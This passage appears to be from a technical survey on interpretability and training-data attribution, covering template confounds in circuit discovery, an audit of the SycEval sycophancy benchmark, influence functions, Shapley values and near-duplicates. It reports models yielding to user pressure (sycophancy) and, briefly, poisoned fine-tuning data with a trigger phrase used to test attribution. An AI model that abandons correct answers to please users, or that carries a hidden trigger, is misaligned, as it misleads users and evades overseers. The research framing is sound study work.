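|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 10 templates, going from 100 prompts to 10,000 adds the equivalent of fewer than two independent prompts. Spreading 1,000 prompts over 100 templates instead of 10 gives nine times as much information. These figures may be optimistic, because the formula treats the templates as a random sample of possible phrasings. Researchers often write them as variations on one sentence.

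For the association between a feature and a behaviour, the design effect is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρₓρᵧ, where ρₓ is the intraclass correlation of the feature's activation and ρᵧ is that of the variation in behaviour the feature doesn't explain. If a feature varies freely within each template, ρₓ is near zero and the design effect is small. If it is constant within each template, ρₓ is 1 and the design effect rises to 1 + (*m* − 1)ρᵧ. The evidence is therefore most overstated for the features most closely tied to a template's wording.

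The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In the credible-set example, the driver had a *z* of 6, and its Bayes factor was roughly proportional to exp(*z*²/2), which is about 66 million. If that feature were constant within templates and the design effect were 50.5, the correct *z* would be about 0.84, and exp(*z*²/2) would be about 1.4.

### Circuits that change with the wording

The size of ρ depends on whether a model uses the same components for different phrasings. In 2025, Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard reported that EAP-IG, a standard method for finding circuits, produced different circuits when they drew new prompts from the same distribution, and that paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuits dramatically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies these two problems separately, as *resampling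 variance* and *rephrasing variance*.

EAP-IG scores each connection, or *edge*, between components. It starts with a pair of prompts that call for different answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and moves the input from one to the other in small steps. An edge's score is the total change in its activation multiplied by the average gradient across these steps. Wu and colleagues' proposed variant, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results.

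CEAP and EAP-IG scores differ when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose an input *x* rises from 0 to 1. One edge has an activation of *x*² and adds the square of that activation to the output, while another has an activation of *x* and adds 0.9*x*. Their true contributions are 1 and 0.9. CEAP gives exactly those scores, but EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.9, which reverses the ranking. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scoring rule orders edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. The capped-sum model's output is not such a sum, so the proof does not guarantee a correct ordering when edges are redundant.

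Resampling variance was measured by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The tests covered four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks: subject-verb agreement, name completion, and choosing a later year to complete a range of dates. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful to the model. A better attribution score can therefore reduce resampling variance.

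Rephrasing a prompt still changed the circuit that Wu and colleagues found with CEAP. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from different templates and found a separate circuit for every prompt. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

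Averaging across prompts cannot have caused the split, since each prompt had its own circuit. Averaging would have hidden the split, because an edge that matters in only one group of templates gets a diluted score and may drop out of the averaged circuit. Averaging also dilutes the score of an SAE feature that fires on only some of the relevant prompts. If an edge is in every circuit in one group and in none in the other, its intraclass correlation is 1, so 1,000 prompts from 10 templates provide only 10 independent observations of it.

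The two groups may reflect different computations. In "The books that the author", the noun that determines the verb is the last word. In "The author from the villages", it comes earlier, so the model has to carry the information past another noun. A linguist would call both tasks subject-verb agreement, but a model could plausibly use different components for them.

#### Testing sparse models

Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models trained with few non-zero weights have smaller circuits. Such a model might have too few connections for a separate circuit for each template. Wu and colleagues tested this possibility on Gao's models, which specialise in Python code, using two tasks: closing a string with the matching quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif".

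The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose substantially with sparsity, but so did overlap between the two tasks, which became comparable to the overlap between templates on the quotation-mark task. The extra overlap may therefore come from components that serve several unrelated purposes rather than from a single algorithm for each task.

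#### One circuit for each task or for each template

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also warn that interventions may fail on untested phrasings. In one of their examples, patching a circuit they had chosen to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt.

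Gabriel Franco and colleagues found similar template dependence with a different discovery method, and they propose a more practical approach, which is to study circuits one template at a time. This gives researchers a better-defined object to study, but a circuit found on one template is weak evidence of how the model will handle another.

A task with an unlimited number of templates could still have a complete circuit if the number of distinct circuits stopped growing. The agreement result suggests that it would, because 15 sentence structures, each with a singular and a plural version, produced only two clear groups. If most new templates joined an existing group, a few circuits could cover most of a task. Researchers could test this by adding templates and counting the groups. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, though they note that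 no principled way yet exists to tell which templates belong together.

*Unfaithfulness*, |1 − circuit's response/model's response|, can also mislead when researchers compare circuits across templates. A response is the change in output between the two prompts of a pair. If the model's response is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.3, unfaithfulness is 0.4. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts with weak responses. One prompt scored 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. A few phrasings that barely affect the model can therefore dominate an average across templates, so researchers should report the unscaled gap too.

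### Why overlap studies seem to disagree

The near-zero overlap between templates seems to conflict with *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which found highly consistent circuits. Li and Subramani scored the components of five models on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, and took the top 10% for each example as that example's circuit. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. Their measure, *reuse*, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons.

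Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether circuits are compared by their components or by their edges. Suppose one circuit connects A to C and B to D, and another connects A to D and B to C. They contain the same four components but share no edges. Wu and colleagues compared edges, so their circuits could look almost completely different even if they had mostly the same components.

The choice of measure also matters, because reuse with a 50% threshold can miss the pattern that Wu and colleagues found. Suppose a task has two equally common groups of templates whose circuits share no components. Every component then appears in half of the examples' circuits, which is enough to count as part of the task's circuit. Reuse is therefore 100%, even though the average Jaccard index between the groups is zero.

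A stricter threshold, requiring a component to appear in every example's circuit, would reveal it, because reuse in this case would fall to zero. Li and Subramani found average reuse of 38.5% under that rule with EAP-IG, so their component-level circuits did share a core.

But that core was not specific to the task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own component-level circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. As with the sparse models, high overlap between phrasings is weak evidence of a task-specific circuit if unrelated tasks overlap just as much. Neuron-level circuits were more specific but much less consistent, so neither level gave circuits that were both specific and consistent.

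Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, component-level circuits from EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 with those from RelP, which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back through the layers. A study of rephrasing has to keep the scoring method fixed, because differences between methods may otherwise look like effects of the wording.

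An analysis added in June 2026 to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) provides evidence about finer-grained features. Birardi used a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. A cross-layer transcoder is related to an SAE, but its features predict the outputs of feed-forward blocks in several layers. For each of 97 entities, such as a US state, Birardi wrote five prompts with different wording but the same answer, then recorded which features appeared in each prompt's attribution graph.

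The average Jaccard index was 0.465 for states, 0.364 for products, 0.308 for books and 0.286 for paintings. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.465 means they share about 63% of their features, and 0.286 means about 44%. Overlap was higher in early layers than in late ones. For states, it fell from 0.543 to 0.293.

Birardi presents these figures as evidence of stability across phrasings, but the pairs compared seem to differ in state as well as wording. The analysis used 1,225 pairs for states, exactly the number of ways to choose two states from 50. If each pair does combine both changes, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

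The 95% confidence interval for states, 0.462 to 0.468, also looks too narrow. Each pair of states shares a state with 96 other pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If the overlaps of two pairs that share a state had a correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 1 + 96 × 0.25 = 25, and an interval that treated the pairs as independent would be a fifth as wide as it should be.

| Study | Unit | What changes | Measure | Overlap |
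|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Edges | Template group | Jaccard | Near zero |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and blocks | Example | Reuse | 88.6% |
| Li and Subramani | Neurons | Example | Reuse | 3.9% |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and blocks | Task | Jaccard | 0.56 |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and blocks | Scoring method | Jaccard | 0.23 |
| Birardi | Transcoder features | Entity and probably wording | Jaccard | 0.29–0.47 |

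These results are compatible because a model can use most of the same large components for every phrasing while the edges between them, or the neurons inside them, change. Differences in unit and measure could explain the whole gap between the first two rows, but only a study that applied both measures to the same prompts could confirm this.

### When the template varies with the behaviour

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, provides a clear example of the second error. It measures *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to abandon its answer when a user disagrees, and compares "preemptive" objections, which accompany the question, with objections made after the model has answered. On mathematics problems, the sycophancy rate was 61.75% for preemptive objections and 56.52% for later ones, and SycEval attributed the gap to timing.

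Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed another difference between the templates. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the later objection only questions the model's answer, while the preemptive one names an alternative, so the timing of the objection changes together with whether it names an alternative. Gupta and colleagues call a feature that changes with the intended variable in this way a *template confound*, and they point out that no reanalysis of the original data can separate the two.

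They added the missing condition, a later objection that names an answer. Comparing it with the original later objection isolates the effect of naming, and comparing it with the preemptive objection isolates the effect of timing. The table gives percentage-point changes in the *follow rate*, the share of final answers that match what the user asserted. The last column is the sum of the other two and shows what the original comparison would have found.

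| Model and question format | Naming an answer | Objecting earlier, answer named | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) | +20.8 |

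The original comparison would have made preemptive objections look more effective in all five cases, but with naming held constant, they were less effective in three. The free-form results for Llama-3.1-8B also vary with the level of pressure as expected from a naming effect. Naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest levels, but only a few points at the two strongest, where SycEval's later objection already names one.

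The evidence about timing is weaker because the wording still differs. In the multiple-choice version, the user asks why a given answer is right in the preemptive prompt, but says they think the model is wrong in the later objection. This difference may partly explain the reversal.

The result for Qwen2.5-3B also depends on the mix of questions. When the model's first answer was correct, preemptive objections misled it less often than later ones that named an answer (24.6% vs. 43.5%). When its first answer was wrong, preemptive objections corrected it slightly more often (83.1% vs. 77.8%). Combining these figures across the 82 questions gives a fall of about 7 points, which is in the same direction as the 14.3-point fall in the paper's main table but smaller. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting harmful and helpful changes separately.

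SycEval tested proprietary models and pooled all four levels of pressure, so the audit cannot determine how much of the published gap comes from naming. The audit does show that the original design could not isolate the effect of timing.

The audit did not examine internal features, but the same templates would mislead an attribution study. If a researcher compared SAE activations under SycEval's two weakest original conditions, a feature that detects a named answer would be active in one condition and inactive in the other, so it would match timing perfectly. The researcher could easily label it "responds to early objections". Probes, the lasso and knockoffs could not correct the label, because timing and the presence of a named answer are perfectly correlated in the data.

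Ablation might not reveal the mistake either. Naming an answer changes these models' behaviour, so ablating the feature could have a large effect even though its label is wrong. Ablation would help if the feature responded to wording that the model ignores, because removing the feature would then change nothing.

Benchmarks often ask for a short answer so that software can grade it, and the position of this formatting instruction can affect the result. In the free-form test, moving SycEval's instruction from the objection to the question lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in to the objection by 5.1 points and had no meaningful effect on Qwen3-4B. In a multiple-choice test on 36 shared questions, a similar move raised the rate by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B, though the instruction's wording also changed slightly. A feature that looks specific to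 one model may therefore reflect how that model reacts to the template.

### Designs and analyses that help

No single remedy deals with both errors completely.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | Confounding by the factors that the researcher crosses | Understated uncertainty and confounds nobody noticed |
| Paired completions | Differences between prompts | Differences in style or length between completions |
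| Holding out whole templates | Overconfidence about new phrasings | Confounds that all the templates share |
| Resampling by template | Understated uncertainty | Confounding |
| Mixed-effects model | Understated uncertainty, and averages that hide variation between templates | Confounding when a feature never varies within a template |

In a *crossed design*, every template appears with every version of the factor under study. A researcher looking for flattery features could write each template in one version that invites flattery and one that does not. A feature that detects only the template's wording would then be equally active in both versions.

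Fully crossing the factors is not always possible. Timing and naming make four combinations. SycEval's weakest level used two, and Gupta and colleagues added a third. The fourth, a preemptive objection that names no answer, would have nothing to object to, so the audit cannot show whether naming matters as much before the model answers as it does afterwards. Full crossing also requires many conditions, with 32 for five two-level factors. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline needs only six, but it misses interactions between factors.

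OpenAI's attribution studies used *paired completions*, which compare two answers to the same prompt, so the template cannot differ between them. The answers may still follow different patterns. If the misaligned answers are usually longer, features that track length will stand out.

Holding out whole templates tests whether a finding applies to new wording. A random split puts prompts from every template in both the training and test sets, so a feature tied to one template can still pass the test. With ten templates, a researcher could select features on eight and test them on the other two, then repeat with a different pair held out. If the templates' circuits fall into groups, as they did for subject-verb agreement, the researcher should also hold out an entire group, because a template from a group already used for selection is an easier test.

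*Resampling by template* draws whole templates instead of individual prompts. If stability selection draws random halves of a dataset with ten templates of 100 prompts each, nearly every half includes dozens of prompts from each template, so the lasso could select a feature every time even if it matters in only one template. If the researcher draws five whole templates instead, that template is missing from half of the samples, so the feature's selection frequency is at most about 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.6. Confidence intervals from resampling by template still tend to be too narrow when there are only a few templates.

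A *mixed-effects model* uses all the data at once and estimates the variation between templates directly. For prompt *i* from template *t*, with feature activation *x* and behaviour score *y*,

*y*ᵢₜ = α + *u*ₜ + (β + *v*ₜ)*x*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *u*ₜ lets each template have its own average score, and *v*ₜ lets the feature's effect differ between templates. Many analyses include only *u*ₜ, which assumes that the feature has the same effect in every template. If its true effect is 1 in half of the templates and 0 in the rest, a model with only *u*ₜ estimates an average effect of about 0.5 and understates the uncertainty. Including *v*ₜ shows that the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between templates, so the average may not describe the effect in any of them.

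*u*ₜ can also bias the estimate of the feature's effect when templates with high activations happen to have high behaviour scores. Subtracting each template's average activation from *x* prevents this because the estimate then uses only differences within templates. If a feature is constant within every template, the subtraction leaves no variation, so the researcher needs new prompts in which the feature and the template vary separately.

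## Near-duplicates and the influence of single training examples

Training corpora contain near-copies, as do prompt sets built from templates. A *near-duplicate* is a training example that differs only slightly from another, such as a reposted article, a quoted passage or a lightly edited page. Methods that score training examples one at a time can give each near-duplicate in a group a tiny score, even when the text the group shares determines what the model does.

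### From leave-one-out to the influence function

Measuring leave-one-out effects requires retraining the model at least once for each example left out. Researchers therefore usually estimate these effects with an *influence function*, a first-order approximation that needs no retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this tool from robust statistics into modern machine learning.

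Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* for a model with parameters θ. Let *R*(θ) be the average loss over *n* training examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. The derivation, which *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) sets out, has four steps:

1. Give *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Example *z* already has a weight of 1/*n*, so ε = −1/*n* removes it.
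2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero: ∇*R*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0.
3. Expand this equation around θ̂, where ∇*R* is zero, and keep only first-order terms. This leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0. Here Δ is the change in the parameters, and *H* (the *Hessian*) is the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how sharply the training loss curves.
4. Solve for Δ and set ε = −1/*n*, which gives Δ ≈ (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

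Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test query *q* gives the estimated effect of the removal on that query:

change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

A positive value means that removing *z* would make the model worse on the query. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. For the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on one test image, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

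The derivation fits neural networks less well. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues and add a constant to the diagonal (damping). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, warn that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

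The effect of a single training example is also hard to measure in a network, because two training runs on the same data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network many times without particular examples. The outputs varied so much between runs that predicted and measured effects had a correlation near zero. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed small differences between the examples' effects, which the predictions tracked.

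### Ten copies of one point

A one-parameter model shows how copies affect these scores. It predicts θ*x*, and its training set consists of ten copies of the point *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 minimises 10(1 − θ)² + θ², which gives θ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Without the penalty, θ would be exactly 1.

For the influence estimate, dividing the objective by ten gives *R*(θ) = (1 − θ)² + θ²/10, whose second derivative is 2.2. The gradient of one copy's loss is −2(1 − 10/11), or −0.182. The estimated change from removing that copy is therefore (1/10) × (−0.182)/2.2 = −0.0083. Refitting with nine copies gives θ = 9/10, so the true change is 9/10 − 10/11 = −0.0091.

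| | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, and fall if every copy goes | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Fall if one copy goes | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.0091 | 0.000099 |
| Influence estimate of that fall | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.0083 | 0.000098 |
| Shapley value of one copy | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0909 | 0.0099 |

The influence estimate is half the true value for a lone point and within 10% of it when the training set contains ten copies of the point. Leaving out one of the ten copies has a tiny effect, so a better approximation would still give a tiny estimate.

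Copies shrink the influence estimate in two ways. The model already fits the point well because of the other copies, so the point's gradient is 5.5 times smaller than that of a lone point. The copies also make the summed training loss curve 5.5 times more sharply, so a given gradient moves the parameter less. Koh and Liang call this second factor the "resistance" of the other training points. Together, the two factors reduce the estimate about 30-fold.

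Some large-scale tools remove part of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues correct the gradients for curvature, then rescale them so that each score is a cosine similarity. An exact copy of the query then scores 1, the maximum, however many copies the corpus holds. This helps find the copies, but the score no longer estimates what removing one would do.

Retraining does not avoid the problem, because the number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If the noise between runs stays the same, an effect of 0.0091 needs about 3,000 times as many runs as an effect of 0.5.

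All the scores for ten copies are correct answers to different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How fast does the fit fall as one copy loses weight, extended in a straight line to full removal? | 0.0083 |
| How far does the fit fall if one copy goes and nine stay? | 0.0091 |
| How much does a copy add, on average, if the copies arrive in random order? | 0.0909 |
| How far does the fit fall if all ten copies go? | 0.909 |

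Someone who asks a company to delete one web page should expect an effect of 0.0091 if nine copies stay in the corpus. An author who wants to know how much all the copies of a text together affect the model needs the effect of removing all ten, which is 0.91, or 100 times larger.

### Shapley values for training data

The first of the ten copies to be added raises the fit from 0 to 0.5, the second adds 0.167, and the tenth adds 0.0091, whatever order the copies are in. Each copy's leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.0091, its contribution when added last. Each copy is equally likely to take any place in the order, so each has a Shapley value of 0.0909, a tenth of the total fit of 0.909.

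Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this value, which they call Data Shapley, as a fair way to pay people for data. They require that an example that never changes performance gets zero, that interchangeable examples get equal values, and that values add up across tasks. Leave-one-out satisfies all three conditions, although they argue that it doesn't. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) separately lists *efficiency*, which requires the individual values to sum to the value of the whole dataset. Leave-one-out fails this condition. The ten Shapley values sum to 0.909, while the ten leave-one-out effects sum to only 0.0909.

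Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by adding training examples in random orders, retraining after each addition, and stopping when further examples make little difference. When they searched for mislabelled examples, this method found errors sooner than leave-one-out, which did little better than random inspection on two of the three models. Even with these shortcuts, the method needs far too many training runs for a large language model.

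Equal sharing also rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that someone who duplicates a whole dataset receives half of its value without adding any information. In the ridge example, a lone point earns its owner 0.5. If another person adds nine copies, the owner's share falls to 0.0909 and the copier receives 0.818. The paper proposes a version of Data Shapley that accounts for which data came from which. For instance, if the original were always added before its copies, its owner would keep 0.5 and the copies would share the remaining 0.409.

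The value assigned to duplicated data also depends on whether the unit is a source or a single data point. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes a task that succeeds only if the data include both *x*₁ and *x*₂. One source supplies *x*₁, another supplies *x*₂, and a third supplies *x*₂ twice. If each source counts as one unit, the second and third have the same value, 1/6. Valuing each point separately and adding up the values within each source would give the third source twice as much as the second.

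### Low self-influence and memorised text

Privacy researchers measure memorisation with *self-influence*, a relative of the leave-one-out effect. An example's self-influence is how much training on it lowers the model's loss on that example. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested how near-duplicates affect this measure.

Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, on questions and answers from the Natural Questions dataset. The data contained 1,000 unique records and 100 records in five versions each, making 1,500 in total. One version had the real answer, and the other four each had one answer token replaced with a random token. They trained 1,000 models, including each record in each model's training set with probability one half. The influence of record *i* on record *t* is the average loss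 on *t* among models trained without *i*, minus the average among models trained with it. The same 1,000 models can therefore be used to calculate the influence of every record on every other.

To measure extraction, they trained a model on all 1,500 records, prompted it with each question and compared its answer with the real one. They scored the match with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

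| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the model's reproductions of their answers had BLEU scores about five times as high. Ranking records by self-influence would therefore have put the unique records at the top, even though they were less extractable.

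Self-influence is a difference between two losses, and it can be small because both are high or because both are low. In the ridge example, removing a lone point raises the squared error on it from 0.25 to 1. Removing one of ten copies raises the error only from 0.008 to 0.010, because the model still learns the point from the other nine. To distinguish a duplicated text that the model has learned from a text it never learned, a privacy auditor also has to check the loss itself or attempt extraction.

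The random training sets probably make the drop in self-influence look smaller than a true leave-one-out test would. On average, a model was trained on only two of a record's four near-duplicates, and one model in 16 was trained on none of them. In the ridge example with ten copies, averaging over random training sets in the same way gives each copy an effect of 0.036, about four times its leave-one-out effect.

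"Extraction" here rarely means a perfect copy. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model reproduced a sentence about the American market word for word but gave the wrong inventor and date. That answer scored 0.499. Scores varied widely among records with near-duplicates (standard deviation 0.313).

#### The full distribution of influences

Examining every record's influence on a target can reveal near-duplicates that self-influence misses. For one record with near-duplicates, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four altered versions. Meeus and colleagues summarise this pattern with the ratio in the last row of the table, the *top-1 influence margin*. The two groups' average margins were about nine standard deviations apart, compared with about four for self-influence. The distribution of influences also identifies records to test together,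 although adding up their separate influences can still understate their group effect.

They then looked for natural duplicates in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained 1,000 image classifiers using a pool of 20,000 images and computed the margin for each image with above-median self-influence. The image with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The other image was a visible near-duplicate, and the next five cases were also near-duplicates.

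Six cases show that a low margin can reveal duplicates, but not how many duplicates it misses. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence avoids images on which no training example has much influence. But it may also exclude the most heavily duplicated images, because an image with many copies has low self-influence for the reasons above.

### Correlated tokens within a document

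The same difficulty arises when researchers ask which words of a training document mattered. A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on predicting each token, so the document's gradient and influence score also split into one part per token. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue in *Correcting Influence* that this split treats tokens as independent, when in real text a token's score also reflects the tokens that tend to accompany it.

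The split is exact, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A token's score estimates what would happen if training put no weight on *predicting* that token but kept it in the text as context for everything after it, so the score does not measure the full effect of having the word in the text. If a name appears ten times, the model can learn the associated fact from any of the mentions, and no single score measures the effect of deleting the name.

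Yu and colleagues move the calculation from tokens to SAE features. They fine-tune a model on a task, insert an SAE at a middle layer, and treat the feature activations as the input to the later layers. For feature *j* with activation *r*ⱼ on a training example, the score is

*I*ⱼ = −*r*ⱼ × ∂/∂*r*ⱼ [*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*G*(*r*)]

*G*(*r*) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the later layers' parameters, and *g* is the same gradient for the test question. The score measures how much the feature's activation contributes to the example's influence, and is zero if the feature is off. One backward pass gives the scores for all features. The method then maps each feature back to the tokens it fires on.

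In one case, the test question was why Orion seems to change position in the sky. The most influential training example was about the Earth's rotation making stars appear to move. One feature fired on both "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky", so the method assigned credit to the whole phrase instead of dividing it among the words.

Yu and colleagues report that 98.67% of SAE feature pairs have a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value, compared with 64.9% of pairs for text embeddings and 2.0% for the activations that the SAE receives. They offer this as evidence that the SAE features are less entangled. But features that seldom fire will have low correlations with most others, and a high overall share can hide many near-copies. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, the 1.33% of pairs with a correlation of 0.1 or more would number about 665,000.

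They also ablated the highest-scoring features in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. This damaged the answers more than ablating features chosen by activation strength, by frequency or at random. Keeping only the highest-scoring features also preserved more correct answers. These tests show that the features affect the model's answers, but not that training on the highlighted tokens caused the model to answer that way. Testing that would require changing the tokens and retraining.

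Yu and colleagues do not compare their scores with standard attribution methods, so it is unknown whether the correction improves on ordinary token scores. They acknowledge that the last step can blur the result when several correlated tokens activate one feature, which brings back part of the original problem.

### Which counterfactual a score estimates

The figures of 0.0091 and 0.909 for the ten copies measure different things, whereas 0.0083 and 0.0091 differ because one approximates the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalise this distinction in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, defining an influence by three choices: the *behaviour* measured, such as the loss or the logit of an answer; the *intervention* on the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight; and the *training process* that follows, such as full retraining or a single gradient step. Two methods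 that differ in any of these can give different results even if both are exact.

They measured the disagreement on two image datasets, using a logistic regression for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and a small neural network for CIFAR-10. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

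| Choice | Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong answer | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

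The last row matters most in practice. Methods that compare gradients directly and methods that use the Hessian are both meant to measure influence, yet their rankings were almost unrelated. Changing the measured behaviour from loss to logit also reversed the order of about 30% of pairs on FashionMNIST.

Giving a training example extra weight is equivalent to duplicating it. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 FashionMNIST images that Li and colleagues used in each run, an extra weight of 0.001 is equivalent to adding 20 copies of an example, and 0.1 to adding 2,000. As the extra weight increases, the ranking of examples by the effect of duplicating them gradually diverges from the ranking by the effect of removing them.

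The CIFAR-10 results for intervention are harder to interpret. The two scores had the same sign for only 5% of candidates at the smaller weight and 11% at the larger, whereas unrelated scores would usually agree about half the time. A likely explanation is that further optimisation of an incompletely trained network changes its loss in the same direction whichever example the researcher alters. If so, the near-zero τ is weak evidence about removal and extra weight.

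The choice of which behaviour to attribute also matters for language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations from a different question. They ranked the training examples and measured each ranking's average precision in finding the corrupted ones, which is about 0.10 for a random ranking. For wrong answers, rankings based on the answer's logit or margin reached 0.64 to 0.94, while those based on the loss over the explanation reached 0.11 to 0.13. Explanation loss did better on mismatched explanations, scoring 0.596 with simple gradient similarity, compared with 0.242 for answer margin.

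In another test, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. These examples shared a few fixed phrases, which made them partly redundant. Gradient similarity, computed from the answer logit in the finished model, had an average precision of 0.221. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities from several points during training, reached 0.872. Redundancy may explain part of this gap, though Li and colleagues did not test that. In the ridge example, each copy's gradient is 11 times larger before training than after, because the model has not yet learned the point from the other copies.

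## Estimating and testing the influence of groups of training examples

In the ridge example, removing all ten copies of a point lowers the model's fit by 0.909, but the ten influence estimates add up to only 0.083. Summing overestimates the effect when copies are added. The first copy raises the fit from 0 to 0.5, so a sum over ten copies predicts a rise of 5, when the true rise is 0.909.

Both errors occur because each additional copy improves the fit less than the one before, while the sum assumes that every copy has the same effect as one copy at the current count. The sum therefore underestimates the effect of removing most of a large set of copies and overestimates the effect of adding many copies to a small set. The errors reverse for examples that work only in combination. If a model needs two facts to answer a question, removing either one leaves it unable to answer, and the sum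 counts that loss twice.

### An influence function with an interaction term

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. Let *f* be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, and let *u*ᵢ = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, θ̂), so that removing example *i* from *n* training examples moves the parameters by about *u*ᵢ/*n*. Removing a group *S* then moves them by about δ = (1/*n*)Σᵢ *u*ᵢ. The standard influence function assumes that *f* changes in a straight line along δ. Heo and colleagues keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

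*f*(θ̂ + δ) − *f*(θ̂) ≈ ∇*f*ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ*H*_f δ

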